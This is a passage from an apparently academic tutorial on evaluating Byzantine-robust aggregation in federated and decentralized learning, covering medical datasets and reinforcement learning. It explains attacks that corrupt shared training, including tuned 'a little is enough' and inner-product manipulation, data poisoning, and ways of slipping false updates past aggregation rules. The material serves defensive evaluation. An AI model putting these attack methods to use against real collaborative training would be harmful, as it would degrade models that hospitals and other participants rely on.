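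That minimum depends on which attacks are tested. Adding an attack can lower it but never raise it, so the reported figure is an upper limit on what the rule retains against a determined opponent. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% used simplistic attacks and about 30% tested only on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They consider MNIST intrinsically robust, meaning that models do well on it even under attack. An easy dataset is also a poor test of collaboration, because an agent that does well alone has little to gain from its peers.

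At least one attack should therefore adapt to the rule. Khan and colleagues use one that starts from the honest average, picks a harmful direction, and looks for the largest step in that direction that still gets past the rule. The library of González and colleagues has tuned versions of inner-product manipulation and "a little is enough", which try a range of strengths in every round and use the one that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest average.

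The five-agent example from the beginning shows why tuning an attack's strength matters. Four honest agents send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.4, and the server uses Multi-Krum to average the best four of five updates. If the attacker sends 0.35, the rule excludes it and returns the honest mean of 1.00. If the attacker sends 0.36, its score is slightly better than the honest 1.4's, so the rule drops the 1.4 instead and returns 0.74. No other value does more harm. A fixed attack would send this value only by chance, but a search over strengths finds it easily. Tuning doesn't help against the median, because every value up to 0.9 gives the same output.

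This kind of search maximises the damage in one round, which may not maximise it over a whole training run, so the suite should still include the fixed attacks. The search is also the most obvious omission from the table above. The truncated-quadratic rule does best in the worst case, at 93.4%, but it was designed to ignore updates beyond a certain radius, and none of the six attacks searches for the most harmful vector just inside that radius.

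Readers should check published worst-case scores against the results for each attack where they can. The same paper lists a worst case of 62.0% for the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with four attackers, but inner-product manipulation lowered the score to 46.8%. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low, so an evaluator should average over seeds before taking the minimum and repeat the worst attack with new seeds.

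### Poisoned data and arbitrary messages

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt their training data before the run but follow the protocol. In reinforcement learning, the corrupted data can be whole trajectories. Fully Byzantine agents can also watch the honest messages and change their own in response. Earlier theory gave similar guarantees for the training loss under both threats, but test results in experiments were repeatedly worse under Byzantine attacks.

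Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, explain this difference through stability. An algorithm is stable if replacing one honest training example hardly changes the loss of the resulting model on any input. The more stable the algorithm, the smaller its generalization error. For convex losses and a rule that averages the n − f most consistent updates, they prove that misbehaving agents add instability of order

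- f/(n − f) under data poisoning;
- at least √(f/(n − 2f)) under Byzantine attack, if at least a third of the agents are Byzantine.

With 15 agents and five attackers, these expressions are 0.5 and 1. With seven attackers, they are 0.9 and 2.6.

The proof uses an attack that makes the outcome depend on a single training example. Suppose five honest agents send +1, another five send −1, and five Byzantine agents send 2. The rule averages the ten most consistent updates, which come from the attackers and the +1 group, and returns 1.5. Now replace one training example of an agent in the +1 group. The attackers notice the slight change in its update and switch to an enormous value, which the rule rejects. The ten honest updates remain and almost cancel out, so the model hardly moves. Poisoners cannot do this, because they must fix their data before training and can send only gradients computed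 from that data.

When fewer than a third of the agents are attackers, the evidence is numerical. In simulations with 15 agents and one to seven attackers, Boudou and colleagues found a larger generalization error under their Byzantine attack than under the worst poisoning attack for every number of attackers. It is an open question whether the gap is more than a constant factor when the fraction of attackers is below a third. The examples are also worst cases, so they don't predict how much the two kinds of attack will differ in effect on a given dataset.

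A suite that contains only label flipping thus supports a claim only about poisoned data, which is sometimes enough. Boudou and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, can force each agent to compute its updates from a dataset it committed to in advance, without revealing the data. An evaluation of a system that uses these proofs can focus on poisoning, provided the proofs cover every message.

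### Setting the assumed number of attackers

Many aggregation rules require an estimate of the number of attackers. Experiments usually supply the true number, which a real server does not know. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) studied what happens when the assumed number f̂ differs from the true number f.

If f̂ is too low, attackers can make the error arbitrarily large. A trimmed mean over 16 agents with f̂ = 3 drops the three largest and three smallest values in each coordinate and averages the other ten. If four attackers all send 1,000, one of their values remains in that average and shifts the result by about 100.

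If f̂ is too high, the rule stays robust but ignores honest agents. Suppose that n − f̂ agents send 0 and f̂ agents send 1. A rule that tolerates f̂ attackers must return 0, since the agents that sent 1 could all be Byzantine. But if they are honest, and the f actual attackers are among those that sent 0, the squared error is f̂/(n − f − f̂) times the honest spread. No rule that tolerates f̂ attackers can therefore have a robustness coefficient κ below

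f̂/(n − f − f̂).

For 16 agents and four attackers, this limit rises from 0.5 at f̂ = 4 to 1.4 at f̂ = 7. Chen and colleagues prove that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this limit. Their result establishes how the error grows with f̂, but the factor is far too large to predict a score.

Their experiment used a trimmed mean and 16 agents that learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. The attackers sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

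| Assumed f̂ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, very different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

A server that allowed for only three of the four attackers lost 43 to 50 points, while assuming three too many lost 2 points on similar data and 11 on very different data. When in doubt, the server should assume too many. However, the most cautious setting lost 22 points on very different data when there were no attackers.

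Noise was also a weak test here. With very different data and f̂ = 4, the model did 6 points better with four attackers than with none. A likely reason is that noise values were among the highest and lowest in each coordinate, so the rule trimmed fewer honest values. A coordinated attack would probably have made the correct setting look worse.

The trade-off also applies to the medians, even though they need no f̂. With 16 agents, a trimmed mean with f̂ = 7 keeps only the two middle values, which makes it the coordinate-wise median. Using the coordinate-wise median therefore means always assuming the maximum number of attackers.

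### How many agents a rule needs

Some rules also require a minimum number of agents. Krum's condition, n ≥ 2f + 3, ensures that each score counts at least f + 1 neighbours, so they cannot all be attackers. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates, then drops 2f extreme values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Its condition, n ≥ 4f + 3, leaves at least three values to average.

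| Agents | Most attackers for a median | For Krum | For Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

Software may run a rule without raising an error even when the rule's condition is not met. Suppose three honest agents send 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4, and Krum expects one attacker among the four agents. Krum scores each update by its distance to a single neighbour. If the attacker sends 1.41, that update and the honest 1.4 have by far the best scores. If it sends 0.69, that update and the honest 0.7 do. The attacker can therefore choose which honest agent the model follows.

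The harm is still limited, and Bareilles and colleagues prove that a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour has a finite κ whenever n > 2f. But for four agents and one attacker, their upper bound on κ is 8.7, which is far too large to guarantee that collaboration helps. An evaluator can include such cases but should mark them as outside the rule's original condition.

When the server weights agents by the size of their data, the attackers' share of the total weight matters as well as their number. In Malkani's skin-lesion data, one of the six centres has more than half of the total weight, so a weighted median returns whatever that centre sends and fails if that centre is malicious.

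### Attackers among an agent's neighbours

In a peer-to-peer network, robustness depends on how many attackers send updates to each honest agent. Suppose two of 20 agents are Byzantine, and both are among an honest agent's three neighbours. Two of the four updates it aggregates, including its own, are then false, and no aggregation rule can help, even though only a tenth of the network is Byzantine.

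Random sampling spreads this risk but does not remove it. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025), each agent asks a new random set of peers for their models in every round. One experiment had 100 agents, ten of them Byzantine, and each honest agent sampled 15 peers in each of 200 rounds. A sample contains 1.5 attackers on average, but 17% of samples contain three or more, so rounding the average up to f̂ = 2 would be too low for those samples. Of the 18,000 samples drawn by honest agents, about 11 should contain six attackers, and there is an even chance that at least one contains seven or more.

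El Mrini and colleagues therefore configure the rule for seven attackers among 16 models, or 44%, which they call the effective adversarial fraction. The sample size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the network's size. In their simulation of 100,000 agents, a tenth of them Byzantine, sampling 30 peers was enough to keep an honest majority in every sample for 200 rounds.

The same calculation applies when a server selects some of the agents in each round, except that there is one sample per round instead of one per agent. In either case, the evaluator should record the largest number of attackers in any sample and set f̂ accordingly. In a fixed network, the attackers' positions also matter, so the evaluator should test an unfavourable placement and report the score of the most exposed honest agent.

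### A fixed fraction or a fixed number

A curve of performance against group size depends on whether the number of attackers grows with the group. Yin and colleagues assume a fixed fraction of attackers, which suits an open network where newcomers are as likely to be malicious as existing members. A fixed number suits a network where a known set of machines may be compromised and new members are trustworthy.

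By the lighter-tail rate given earlier, the squared error under attack is roughly 1 + f²/n times the all-honest error.

| Agents | Two attackers | A tenth are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.004 | 11 |

If the number of attackers stays at two as workers are added, the attacked curve approaches the honest one because the fraction of attackers falls, which is easy to mistake for an effect of the rule. If the fraction is fixed instead, the curves move apart even though the rule works as well as before.

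Many benchmarks add agents by dividing the same dataset into smaller parts. The total amount of data stays the same, so the all-honest error does too. With a fixed fraction of attackers, the attacked error rises with the number of agents. But independent training also gets worse, because each agent has less data of its own, so the share of the gain recovered can stay high even as the attacked error rises. The evaluator should state whether new agents bring new data, and plot all three errors as well as the share.

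### A minimal test grid

For a rule tested on 20 agents, the following grid covers the main choices at a moderate cost.

| Part | Attackers f | Assumed f̂ | Attacks | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main tests | 2 and 4 | Equal to f | Noise, label flipping, sign flipping, inner-product manipulation, "a little is enough", and one tuned to the rule | 12 |
| No attack | 0 | 2 and 4 | None | 2 |
| Wrong assumption | 4 | 3 and 8 | The one tuned to the rule | 2 |

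Running each cell on both similar and very different data gives 32 cells, or 160 runs per rule with five seeds. The independent and honest references need additional runs, but all rules can share them. Four attackers among 20 agents matches the 20% that Khan and colleagues describe as a common benchmark, and is also the most that Bulyan allows. Bulyan cannot run with f̂ = 8, and rules without an f̂ can skip the last part. The mimic attack is worth adding on very different data. A claim that a rule tolerates attacks by almost half of the agents also needs runs with eight or nine attackers.

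## Separating lost data, the cost of the rule and the damage of the attack

The score under attack shows how much of the gain from collaboration is missing, but it doesn't separate the three causes. The attackers contribute no honest data, the aggregation rule discards part of what honest agents send, and some false updates still get through. A better rule can reduce the damage from false updates, but it can't replace the honest data that the attackers didn't contribute.

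### Splitting the shortfall

Separating these causes takes one run beyond the six described earlier, in which the robust rule combines the updates of the honest agents alone. Write A for the score of all-honest averaging, H for honest-only averaging, C for the robust rule on the honest agents alone, and R for the robust rule under attack. Then

A − R = (A − H) + (H − C) + (C − R).

The first bracket is the loss from missing data, the second is the cost of the rule, and the third is the damage of the attack. Suppose the new run scores 81.5% in the earlier invented example, where an agent reaches 70% alone.

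| Run | Score | Loss from the previous run | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-honest averaging | 84 | – | – |
| Honest-only averaging | 83 | 1 | Missing data |
| Robust rule on the honest agents alone | 81.5 | 1.5 | The rule |
| Robust rule under attack | 80 | 1.5 | The attack |

The agent keeps 71% of the 14-point gain. It loses 7% to the missing data, 11% to the rule and 11% to the attack. With this rule, the agent would still lose 2.5 of the 4 lost points if the attackers stayed away, but an evaluator who saw only the first and last scores might attribute all 4 to the attack.

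The size of each part can depend on the order of subtraction. In the table, the evaluator removes the attackers' data first and then switches on the robust rule. The evaluator could instead switch on the rule while all n agents are honest and remove the data afterwards. Suppose the robust rule scores 82 when all n agents are honest.

| Cause | Data removed first | Rule switched on first |
|---|---|---|
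| Missing data | 84 − 83 = 1 | 82 − 81.5 = 0.5 |
| The rule | 83 − 81.5 = 1.5 | 84 − 82 = 2 |
| The attack | 81.5 − 80 = 1.5 | 81.5 − 80 = 1.5 |

In the second order the data seem to matter less, because the rule was already discarding part of what the departing agents contributed. Removing the data first suits an evaluator who compares a rule with the honest-only ceiling. Switching on the rule first shows how much a group loses by using a defence that turns out to be unnecessary. If the evaluator reports all five scores, readers can calculate either version.

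Each part is a difference between two noisy averages, so matching the seeds matters more here than for the total. With five unmatched seeds per run and a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of a difference is about 0.6 points. A true cost of 1.5 points would then be hard to distinguish from zero.

### What a rule costs when nobody attacks

A group pays the cost of the rule whether or not anyone attacks. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that in the worst case this cost rises with the number of attackers the rule can tolerate. Suppose all n agents are honest and x̄ is the average of their updates. Let κ₀ be the smallest constant for which

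‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ₀ · (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

holds for every possible set of updates. Any rule that tolerates f attackers then has κ₀ ≥ f/(n − f).

This is the limit given earlier for a rule that assumes too many attackers, when there are actually none. For 20 agents and f = 4, it is 0.25.

Chen and colleagues list the values of κ₀ for three common rules. The trimmed mean meets the limit exactly. The coordinate-wise median has no setting for f, and its κ₀ is always close to the maximum, which is 0.82 for 20 agents. The geometric median has a κ₀ of 1, which makes the right side of the inequality the average squared distance of a single update from x̄. In the worst case, the geometric median is therefore no closer to the group's average than an agent's own update typically is.

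These errors do not disappear over a training run. For some loss functions, gradient descent with a rule that tolerates f attackers never gets the excess loss below

f/(n − f) · G²/(2μ),

even though every agent is honest. Here G² is the heterogeneity of the agents' gradients, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The bound is zero when the agents' gradients agree, so the theory predicts a high cost only for groups with varied data.

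The experiments fit that prediction. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with no attackers, and increased the number of attackers each rule was set to tolerate. When the agents' data differed strongly, plain averaging reached about 89% accuracy. Multi-Krum fell to about 40% when it was set to tolerate seven attackers, and the trimmed mean fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Nearest-neighbour mixing brought the trimmed mean back to as much as 86%, but only when the mixing step was set to tolerate a single attacker, which weakens the protection.

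In the similar experiment by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, the trimmed mean lost 22 points on very different data, and more than half of that loss had already occurred when it allowed for two attackers. The worst-case limit f/(n − f) is 0.14 at that setting, compared with 0.78 when it allows for seven, so the limit is a poor guide to the loss in a particular run.

Nanjing University's *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (2025) describes a practical method that follows from the work of Yang and colleagues. The server uses a robust rule for most of the training and switches to plain averaging near the end if all the machines are healthy. This makes sense in a data centre, where the main concern is crashes, but it is risky against an attacker, who can behave honestly until the switch and then ruin the average with one false update.

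### Every hospital as the attacker

Malkani applied a version of this split to the three medical datasets from earlier: Fed-Heart-Disease (four hospitals), Fed-TCGA-BRCA (breast cancer, six regions) and Fed-ISIC2019 (skin lesions, six centres). The study covers eight rules: plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median and centred clipping. Every rule except Krum, which selects a single update, has a version with equal weights and one that weights hospitals by their number of training examples. Malkani excluded Bulyan from all three datasets, and Krum and Multi-Krum from Fed-Heart-Disease, because these rules need more agents than the datasets have.

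Without attackers, the effect of the aggregation rule on the score varied widely. On the skin-lesion data, plain averaging with equal weights scored 49.6%. Centred clipping scored 0.2 points lower than that, the median 5.3 points lower and Krum 26.4 points lower. On the heart-disease data, however, the median scored 1.9 points higher than plain averaging.

Malkani then made each hospital the attacker in turn, and did the same with each pair of hospitals. Each attacked run has a matching run that uses the same batches but leaves out the attacking hospitals. Picking attackers at random would have mixed the effect of which hospital attacks with the noise between seeds. The whole study took 54,214 training runs.

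The table shows what happened when the largest hospital in each dataset attacked. These hospitals are centre 0 in the skin-lesion data, with 53.4% of the training images, and Cleveland in the heart-disease data, with 40.9% of the training records. "Absence" is the change in score when the hospital leaves, and "attack" is the further change when it returns as an attacker. Both compare runs with the same rule, so neither includes the cost of the rule with everyone present. All figures are in points.

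| Rule | Skin lesions: absence | Skin lesions: attack | Heart disease: absence | Heart disease: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −10.6 | −8.5 | −8.2 | −7.2 |
| Median | −7.5 | −3.8 | −19.1 | +0.3 |
| Geometric median | −7.7 | −3.3 | −15.0 | −1.4 |
| Centred clipping | −10.4 | −2.9 | −19.0 | −1.2 |
| Plain average, weighted | −15.9 | −17.6 | −1.9 | −15.7 |
| Median, weighted | −11.4 | −25.1 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
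| Trimmed mean, weighted | −12.1 | −3.0 | −20.6 | +6.0 |
| Geometric median, weighted | −14.6 | −19.5 | −5.3 | −9.0 |
| Centred clipping, weighted | −15.6 | −16.1 | −3.1 | −11.1 |

On the skin-lesion data, the equally weighted median lost 11.3 points in total. Two thirds of that loss would have occurred if the centre had left, but without the matching run, the defence would appear to have failed.

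On the heart-disease data, the median lost 19.1 points when Cleveland left and nothing measurable from the attack. Plain averaging lost only 8.2 points when Cleveland left, and weighted averaging only 1.9, so the three remaining hospitals evidently had enough data for a much better model than the median produced. This suggests that the median itself caused part of the 19.1-point loss, which Malkani treats as the unavoidable result of losing Cleveland's honest data. If missing data accounts for 8.2 points, the other 10.9 come from using the median with three hospitals instead of four. With four updates, the median averages the two middle values in each coordinate, but with three it keeps only one.

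The order of subtraction has the opposite effect on the skin-lesion data. The median lost less than plain averaging did when the largest centre was absent, because it had given that centre only about half of an equal share of influence.

The run without attackers can even do worse than the attacked run, as it did for the weighted trimmed mean on the heart-disease data. Malkani kept the assumed number of attackers at one when a hospital was absent. Suppose the three remaining hospitals send 0, 0 and 3, whose average is 1. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end returns 0. If an attacker adds a value of 50, the rule drops one of the zeros and the 50 instead of the honest 3, and returns 1.5, which is closer to the average. Setting the assumed number to zero in the run without attackers would not solve the problem, because the trimmed mean would then be a plain average and all the harm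 from trimming honest values would count as damage from the attack. An evaluator therefore has to state which setting that run used.

Averaged over all attacks and attackers, the equally weighted robust rules had no clear benefit over plain averaging on the heart-disease data, ending between 64.1% and 65.0% compared with 64.3%. They did better on the other two datasets, where they lost at most 5.5 points on average, compared with about 9 for plain averaging.

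### Two attacks that distort the result

The two problems with "A little is enough" mentioned earlier could have spoiled the comparison. The standard formula sets z, the number of standard deviations by which the attack shifts the honest mean, so that the false value and the honest values further out can form a majority. With four agents, a majority is three, so two of the three honest values must be further out than the false one. On a bell curve, only half of the values lie beyond the mean, so the false value cannot move past the mean, and the formula gives z = 0.

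If five real attacks each caused a 6-point drop, including this harmless one would lower the average drop to 5 points and make the rule look better than it is. Malkani excluded these runs from the averages and added a version with z fixed at 1.

The other problem is that the attacker in Malkani's version calculated the mean from updates that included the honest one the attacking hospital would have sent. The attacked run therefore contained some of that hospital's honest information, while the matching run contained none. This shifted the estimated effect of the attack by as much as 24.9 points and could make an attack look helpful. Malkani left the attack out of the figures in the table above. In a new evaluation, the attack code should use only the updates of agents that remain honest.

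None of the remaining attacks adapts to the aggregation rule. A stronger attack would do more damage without changing the loss from missing data, so missing data may no longer account for most of the shortfall.

The study is also limited to linear models. Even the one for skin lesions is a single trainable layer on top of a fixed, pretrained network. Deep networks may respond differently. The breast-cancer test data contain only 32 deaths, and the study has a single author and has not been replicated by another group.

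### Weighting hospitals by their data

When all hospitals were honest, giving larger ones more weight improved plain averaging's score on all three datasets, by 5.2 points on the skin-lesion data. With a robust rule, however, weighting can let one large hospital control the result, as happens with the weighted median on the skin-lesion data.

A weighted median sorts the values in each coordinate and returns the one at which the running total of the weights reaches half. Here, that value is always centre 0's. When centre 0 attacked, the score fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. The weighted geometric median failed for the same reason.

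The same rule looked perfectly robust when any two of the other centres attacked. On average, it lost 0.0 points from their absence and 0.0 from their attacks, because it ignored them whether or not they were honest. An evaluator who never tested the largest centre as an attacker could therefore report complete robustness for a rule under which no centres collaborate.

A hospital can lose all its influence even when no other hospital holds half of the data. The heart-disease hospitals have shares of 40.9%, 35.4%, 17.5% and 6.2%. Any two of the three larger ones together hold more than half, so the weighted median always equals the ordinary median of those three. The Swiss hospital, with 6.2%, therefore has no effect on the result, and Malkani measured its influence as exactly zero. The hospital with 17.5% counts as much as the one with 40.9%, which defeats the purpose of the weights.

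Weights can amplify an attack even when the attacker's share is well below the threshold of one half. The largest breast-cancer region holds 28.6% of the patients. When it attacked, weighting raised the damage from 6.9 to 14.5 points with the geometric median and from 8.7 to 14.1 points with centred clipping.

Malkani recommends selecting or trimming updates by count and applying the weights only to those that remain. The weighted trimmed mean and weighted Multi-Krum work this way, and centre 0's attack lowered their scores by only 3.0 and 1.7 points. They also kept some of the benefit of weighting when nobody attacked, since Multi-Krum scored 52.7% with weights and 48.0% without. But if a large attacker's update passes the selection, it still gets its full weight, and Malkani did not test an attack designed to do this. The study also assumes that hospitals report their sizes truthfully,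 but a malicious hospital could claim more patients than it has.

### Losses borne by single hospitals

An average over hospitals hides much of the drop in performance that these rules cause at individual hospitals. On the skin-lesion data, with no attackers, centre 1 scored 74.3% on its own patients with weighted plain averaging and 43.1% with the weighted median. Centre 4's score fell from 48.8% to 33.5%. With the weighted median, both centres had to use a model that followed centre 0 alone.

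With equal weights, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centred clipping tend to reduce the influence of the hospital whose updates are furthest from the others. Size alone does not predict which hospital that will be. On the heart-disease data, it was the smallest, whose influence fell to between 49% and 66% of an equal share. On the skin-lesion data, it was the largest, centre 0, which received 43% of an equal share under the geometric median. The same rule gave the smallest centre over one and a half times an equal share, and that centre scored 91.3% on its own patients, up from 76.6% with plain averaging.

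An attack can raise the overall score while harming one region. On the breast-cancer data, the attack with z = 1 improved the overall ranking of patients by 7.4 points under Krum and by 1.0 to 2.9 points under every other rule. The score of the worst-served honest region fell by 2.9 to 8.8 points. These regional figures are uncertain because there were few deaths, but the attack would have appeared harmless from the overall score alone.

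### A baseline for one centre

None of the matching runs measures how well a hospital could do alone. Malkani's estimate of what a hospital loses by staying out doesn't measure this either, because it tests the other hospitals' model on the absent hospital's patients. With the weighted median on the skin-lesion data, centres 1 to 5 lost at most 0.7 points by leaving, and Malkani concludes that they gain nothing from taking part. Centre 0 determines the model whether or not they take part, so their leaving was almost certain to make little difference. The result does not show whether a small centre would do better with centre 0's model or with its own.

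For centre 0, however, the weighted median happens to provide the missing baseline. If the server adopts centre 0's update in every round, the result is the model that centre 0 would have trained alone. The share of the gain recovered can then be calculated, with weighted plain averaging as the all-honest reference. The scores come from runs without attackers, tested on images from all six centres.

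| Run | Score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 0 alone (weighted median) | 48.9 | 0% |
| Plain average, weighted | 54.8 | 100% |
| Centred clipping, weighted | 54.6 | 97% |
| Multi-Krum, weighted | 52.7 | 64% |
| Plain average, equal weights | 49.6 | 12% |
| Trimmed mean, equal weights | 46.5 | −41% |
| Median, equal weights | 44.3 | −78% |

By this measure, the equally weighted median produced a worse model than centre 0 could have trained alone, even with no attackers. Weighted centred clipping kept nearly all of the gain, but it lost another 16.1 points when centre 0 was malicious. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of collaboration, because nobody tuned the step size or the number of rounds for centre 0 training alone. More than half of the test images also come from centre 0, so the table cannot show how well the five smaller centres would do on their own.

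## Reinforcement learning and bandit agents

A reinforcement learning agent creates its data as it trains, unlike a hospital, which has its records before training starts. The agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and its performance is usually measured by its return, the total reward over an episode. Collaboration is attractive because experience can be slow, expensive or risky to collect, for example with a real robot.

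An attack can also affect the data that honest agents collect. A false update changes the shared policy, which determines the states those agents visit and the data they use for their next updates. An evaluator therefore cannot give an honest agent the same examples in every run, and can keep only the environment, the starting policy and the amount of experience the same.

### Matching experience

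The fairest unit of experience is the environment step, meaning one action and its outcome. If ten agents take 100,000 steps each, the independent baseline is an agent that takes 100,000 steps. An agent that takes a million steps is a useful extra reference because it shows what one agent could achieve with as much experience as the whole group, but no member would have that much experience alone.

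Counting episodes instead can distort the comparison. In CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an episode ends when the pole falls or after 500 steps. A policy may last only 20 steps early in training and all 500 once it is skilled. If two runs have the same number of episodes, the one that learns faster therefore collects far more experience. The step count also includes steps taken by the server and steps whose data the algorithm discards.

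Collaboration can help an agent learn faster, reach a better final policy, or both, and a single score cannot show which. The table gives returns from an invented example.

| Steps per agent | Alone | All honest | Robust rule under attack | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 300 | 220 | 60% |
| 300,000 | 250 | 400 | 370 | 80% |
| 500,000 | 320 | 408 | 400 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 410 | 405 | 50% |

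By a million steps the lone agent has almost caught up, so honest collaboration gains only 10 points, and the attacked group keeps half of that. Collaboration mainly speeds up learning. To reach a return of 400, an agent needs a million steps alone, 500,000 in the attacked group and 300,000 in the honest one. The attacked group therefore saves 500,000 of the 700,000 steps that honest collaboration would save, or 71%.

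An evaluator should show the whole learning curves and report the steps needed to reach a threshold chosen in advance. The report should include runs that never reach the threshold, since leaving them out would make a method look faster than it is. To claim that collaboration produces a better final policy, the evaluator must train until all the curves have levelled off.

### Policy gradients with a server

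*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compared attacked groups with both a single agent and an all-honest group. The agents used policy gradients, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. Each agent estimates this direction from sampled episodes. The estimates are very noisy, which makes false ones easier to hide.

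Their method, FedPG-BR, has the server look for a gradient that lies close to more than half of the others. The server then averages only the gradients within a set distance of it. Next, it refines the policy in several smaller steps, using episodes it samples itself. On average it samples as many as one agent collects in the round, so the trusted server acts as an additional honest learner. An agent training alone has to collect both sets of episodes, so equal numbers of rounds would not give equal experience.

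The main experiments had ten agents, three of them Byzantine, and three tasks: CartPole, LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) and HalfCheetah (making a simulated two-legged robot run). The attackers

- sent random vectors;
- acted at random and sent the resulting gradients;
- multiplied their true gradients by −2.5;
- used "a little is enough" with z = 0.18;
- estimated how far a gradient could stray without being filtered out, and shifted theirs by that distance.

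Fan and colleagues tested two plain federated methods under the first three attacks. On HalfCheetah, both did worse with three attackers than a single agent did. When the attackers acted at random, neither method learned the task. FedPG-BR clearly outperformed its single-agent version on all three tasks and stayed close to the run with ten honest agents, even against the attack designed to target its filter.

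These comparisons were useful for 2021, but they don't give a precise share of the gain because the results are curves without a table of scores. On each task, all methods and group sizes used the same step size, so the independent baseline may be too low. The experiments also had no run with only the seven honest agents.

The theory predicts a smaller benefit under attack than without one. With constants dropped, n agents of which a fraction ε are Byzantine each need

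n^(−2/3) + ε^(4/3)

times as many episodes as a lone agent. For ten agents this is 0.22 if all are honest and 0.42 if three are Byzantine. With the constants included, the guarantee is much weaker. The theorem limits the squared gradient at the end of training, and for these ten agents the part of the limit that comes from noise and attackers is more than 15 times the lone agent's. The theorem therefore does not establish that the attacked group does better, although the experiments suggest that it does.

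### Policy gradients without a server

FedPG-BR depends on a trusted server. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) removes the server. In its method, DecByzPG, each agent sends its gradient to all the others, applies a robust rule to the gradients it receives, and updates its own policy. To keep their models from drifting apart, the agents then exchange parameters several times, and each exchange at least halves the largest distance between the models of a large group of honest agents.

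DecByzPG tolerates fewer than a quarter of the agents being Byzantine. The experiments used 13 agents, three of them Byzantine, which is the most the method allows. On CartPole and LunarLander, the attackers either acted at random, sent very large noise, or chose gradients that brought the group's average close to zero. Jordan and colleagues plotted the honest agents' average return against the number of episodes per agent, over ten runs. Under every attack, DecByzPG learned faster than a single agent and nearly as fast as an unattacked group that used plain averaging. The honest agents' average return does not show whether each of them gained, which matters more here because each agent ends up with its own model.

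Random actions barely harmed plain averaging on CartPole in these experiments, though they broke it on LunarLander. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of attack stopped both plain methods from learning even on CartPole. The studies used different algorithms and different fractions of attackers, so it is unclear which difference mattered. An evaluator testing a new method has to rerun plain averaging under each attack, because an attack that was strong in one study may be weak in another. Jordan and colleagues point out that noise can even help in reinforcement learning, because it can make agents explore more.

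Their theory is less favourable to collaboration than the curves. A lone agent using the same algorithm needs on the order of 1/e³ episodes to bring the size of the gradient below e. With a fixed fraction of attackers, the bound for each member of the group grows as 1/e⁴. For three attackers among 13 agents, with constants dropped, the group's bound exceeds the lone agent's once e is below about 0.19. This is an upper bound, so it does not show that joining the group slows learning, but it does not guarantee a gain either.

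### Q-learning with a frozen table

A small gradient can also occur at a poor policy. Q-learning offers stronger guarantees for problems with few enough states to list. The agent keeps a table, Q, with one entry for each pair of state and action. The entry estimates the total future reward after taking that action in that state and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After a reward r and a move to state s′, the agent has a new estimate,

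r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount applied to the future. Ordinary Q-learning moves the table entry a little towards this estimate after every step.

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, changed this procedure so that many agents could learn one table despite attackers. Training consists of a small number of epochs. In each epoch:

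1. The server sends the current table to all agents, and nobody changes it until the epoch ends.
2. Each honest agent acts in its own copy of the environment. For each pair of state and action, it averages the estimates from all its visits and sends the average to the server.
3. The server combines the agents' averages for each pair with a trimmed mean, and moves the table towards the result.

In many earlier federated methods, agents update their own tables several times before they report. The tables drift apart, and these differences can make attackers' false reports hard to detect. With a frozen table, all honest estimates for a state-action pair have the same expected value, and averaging over many visits brings them close together.

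With N agents that take T steps each, the largest error in any table entry is then of order

1/√(λNT) + ε/√(λT),

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the rewards and γ. Here λ is the fraction of steps on which an agent tries its least-visited pair, so λT is roughly the number of visits to that pair. The first term is the noise that remains after honest collaboration, and the second is the harm from attackers. For an agent alone the error is of order 1/√(λT).

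More data reduces the harm because an attacker has to keep false values within the spread of the honest ones to hide them. If each agent visits a pair 400 times in an epoch instead of 100, the spread of the honest averages halves, and so does the shift that an attacker can hide. Estimates from single visits would lack this advantage, as do gradients from single examples.

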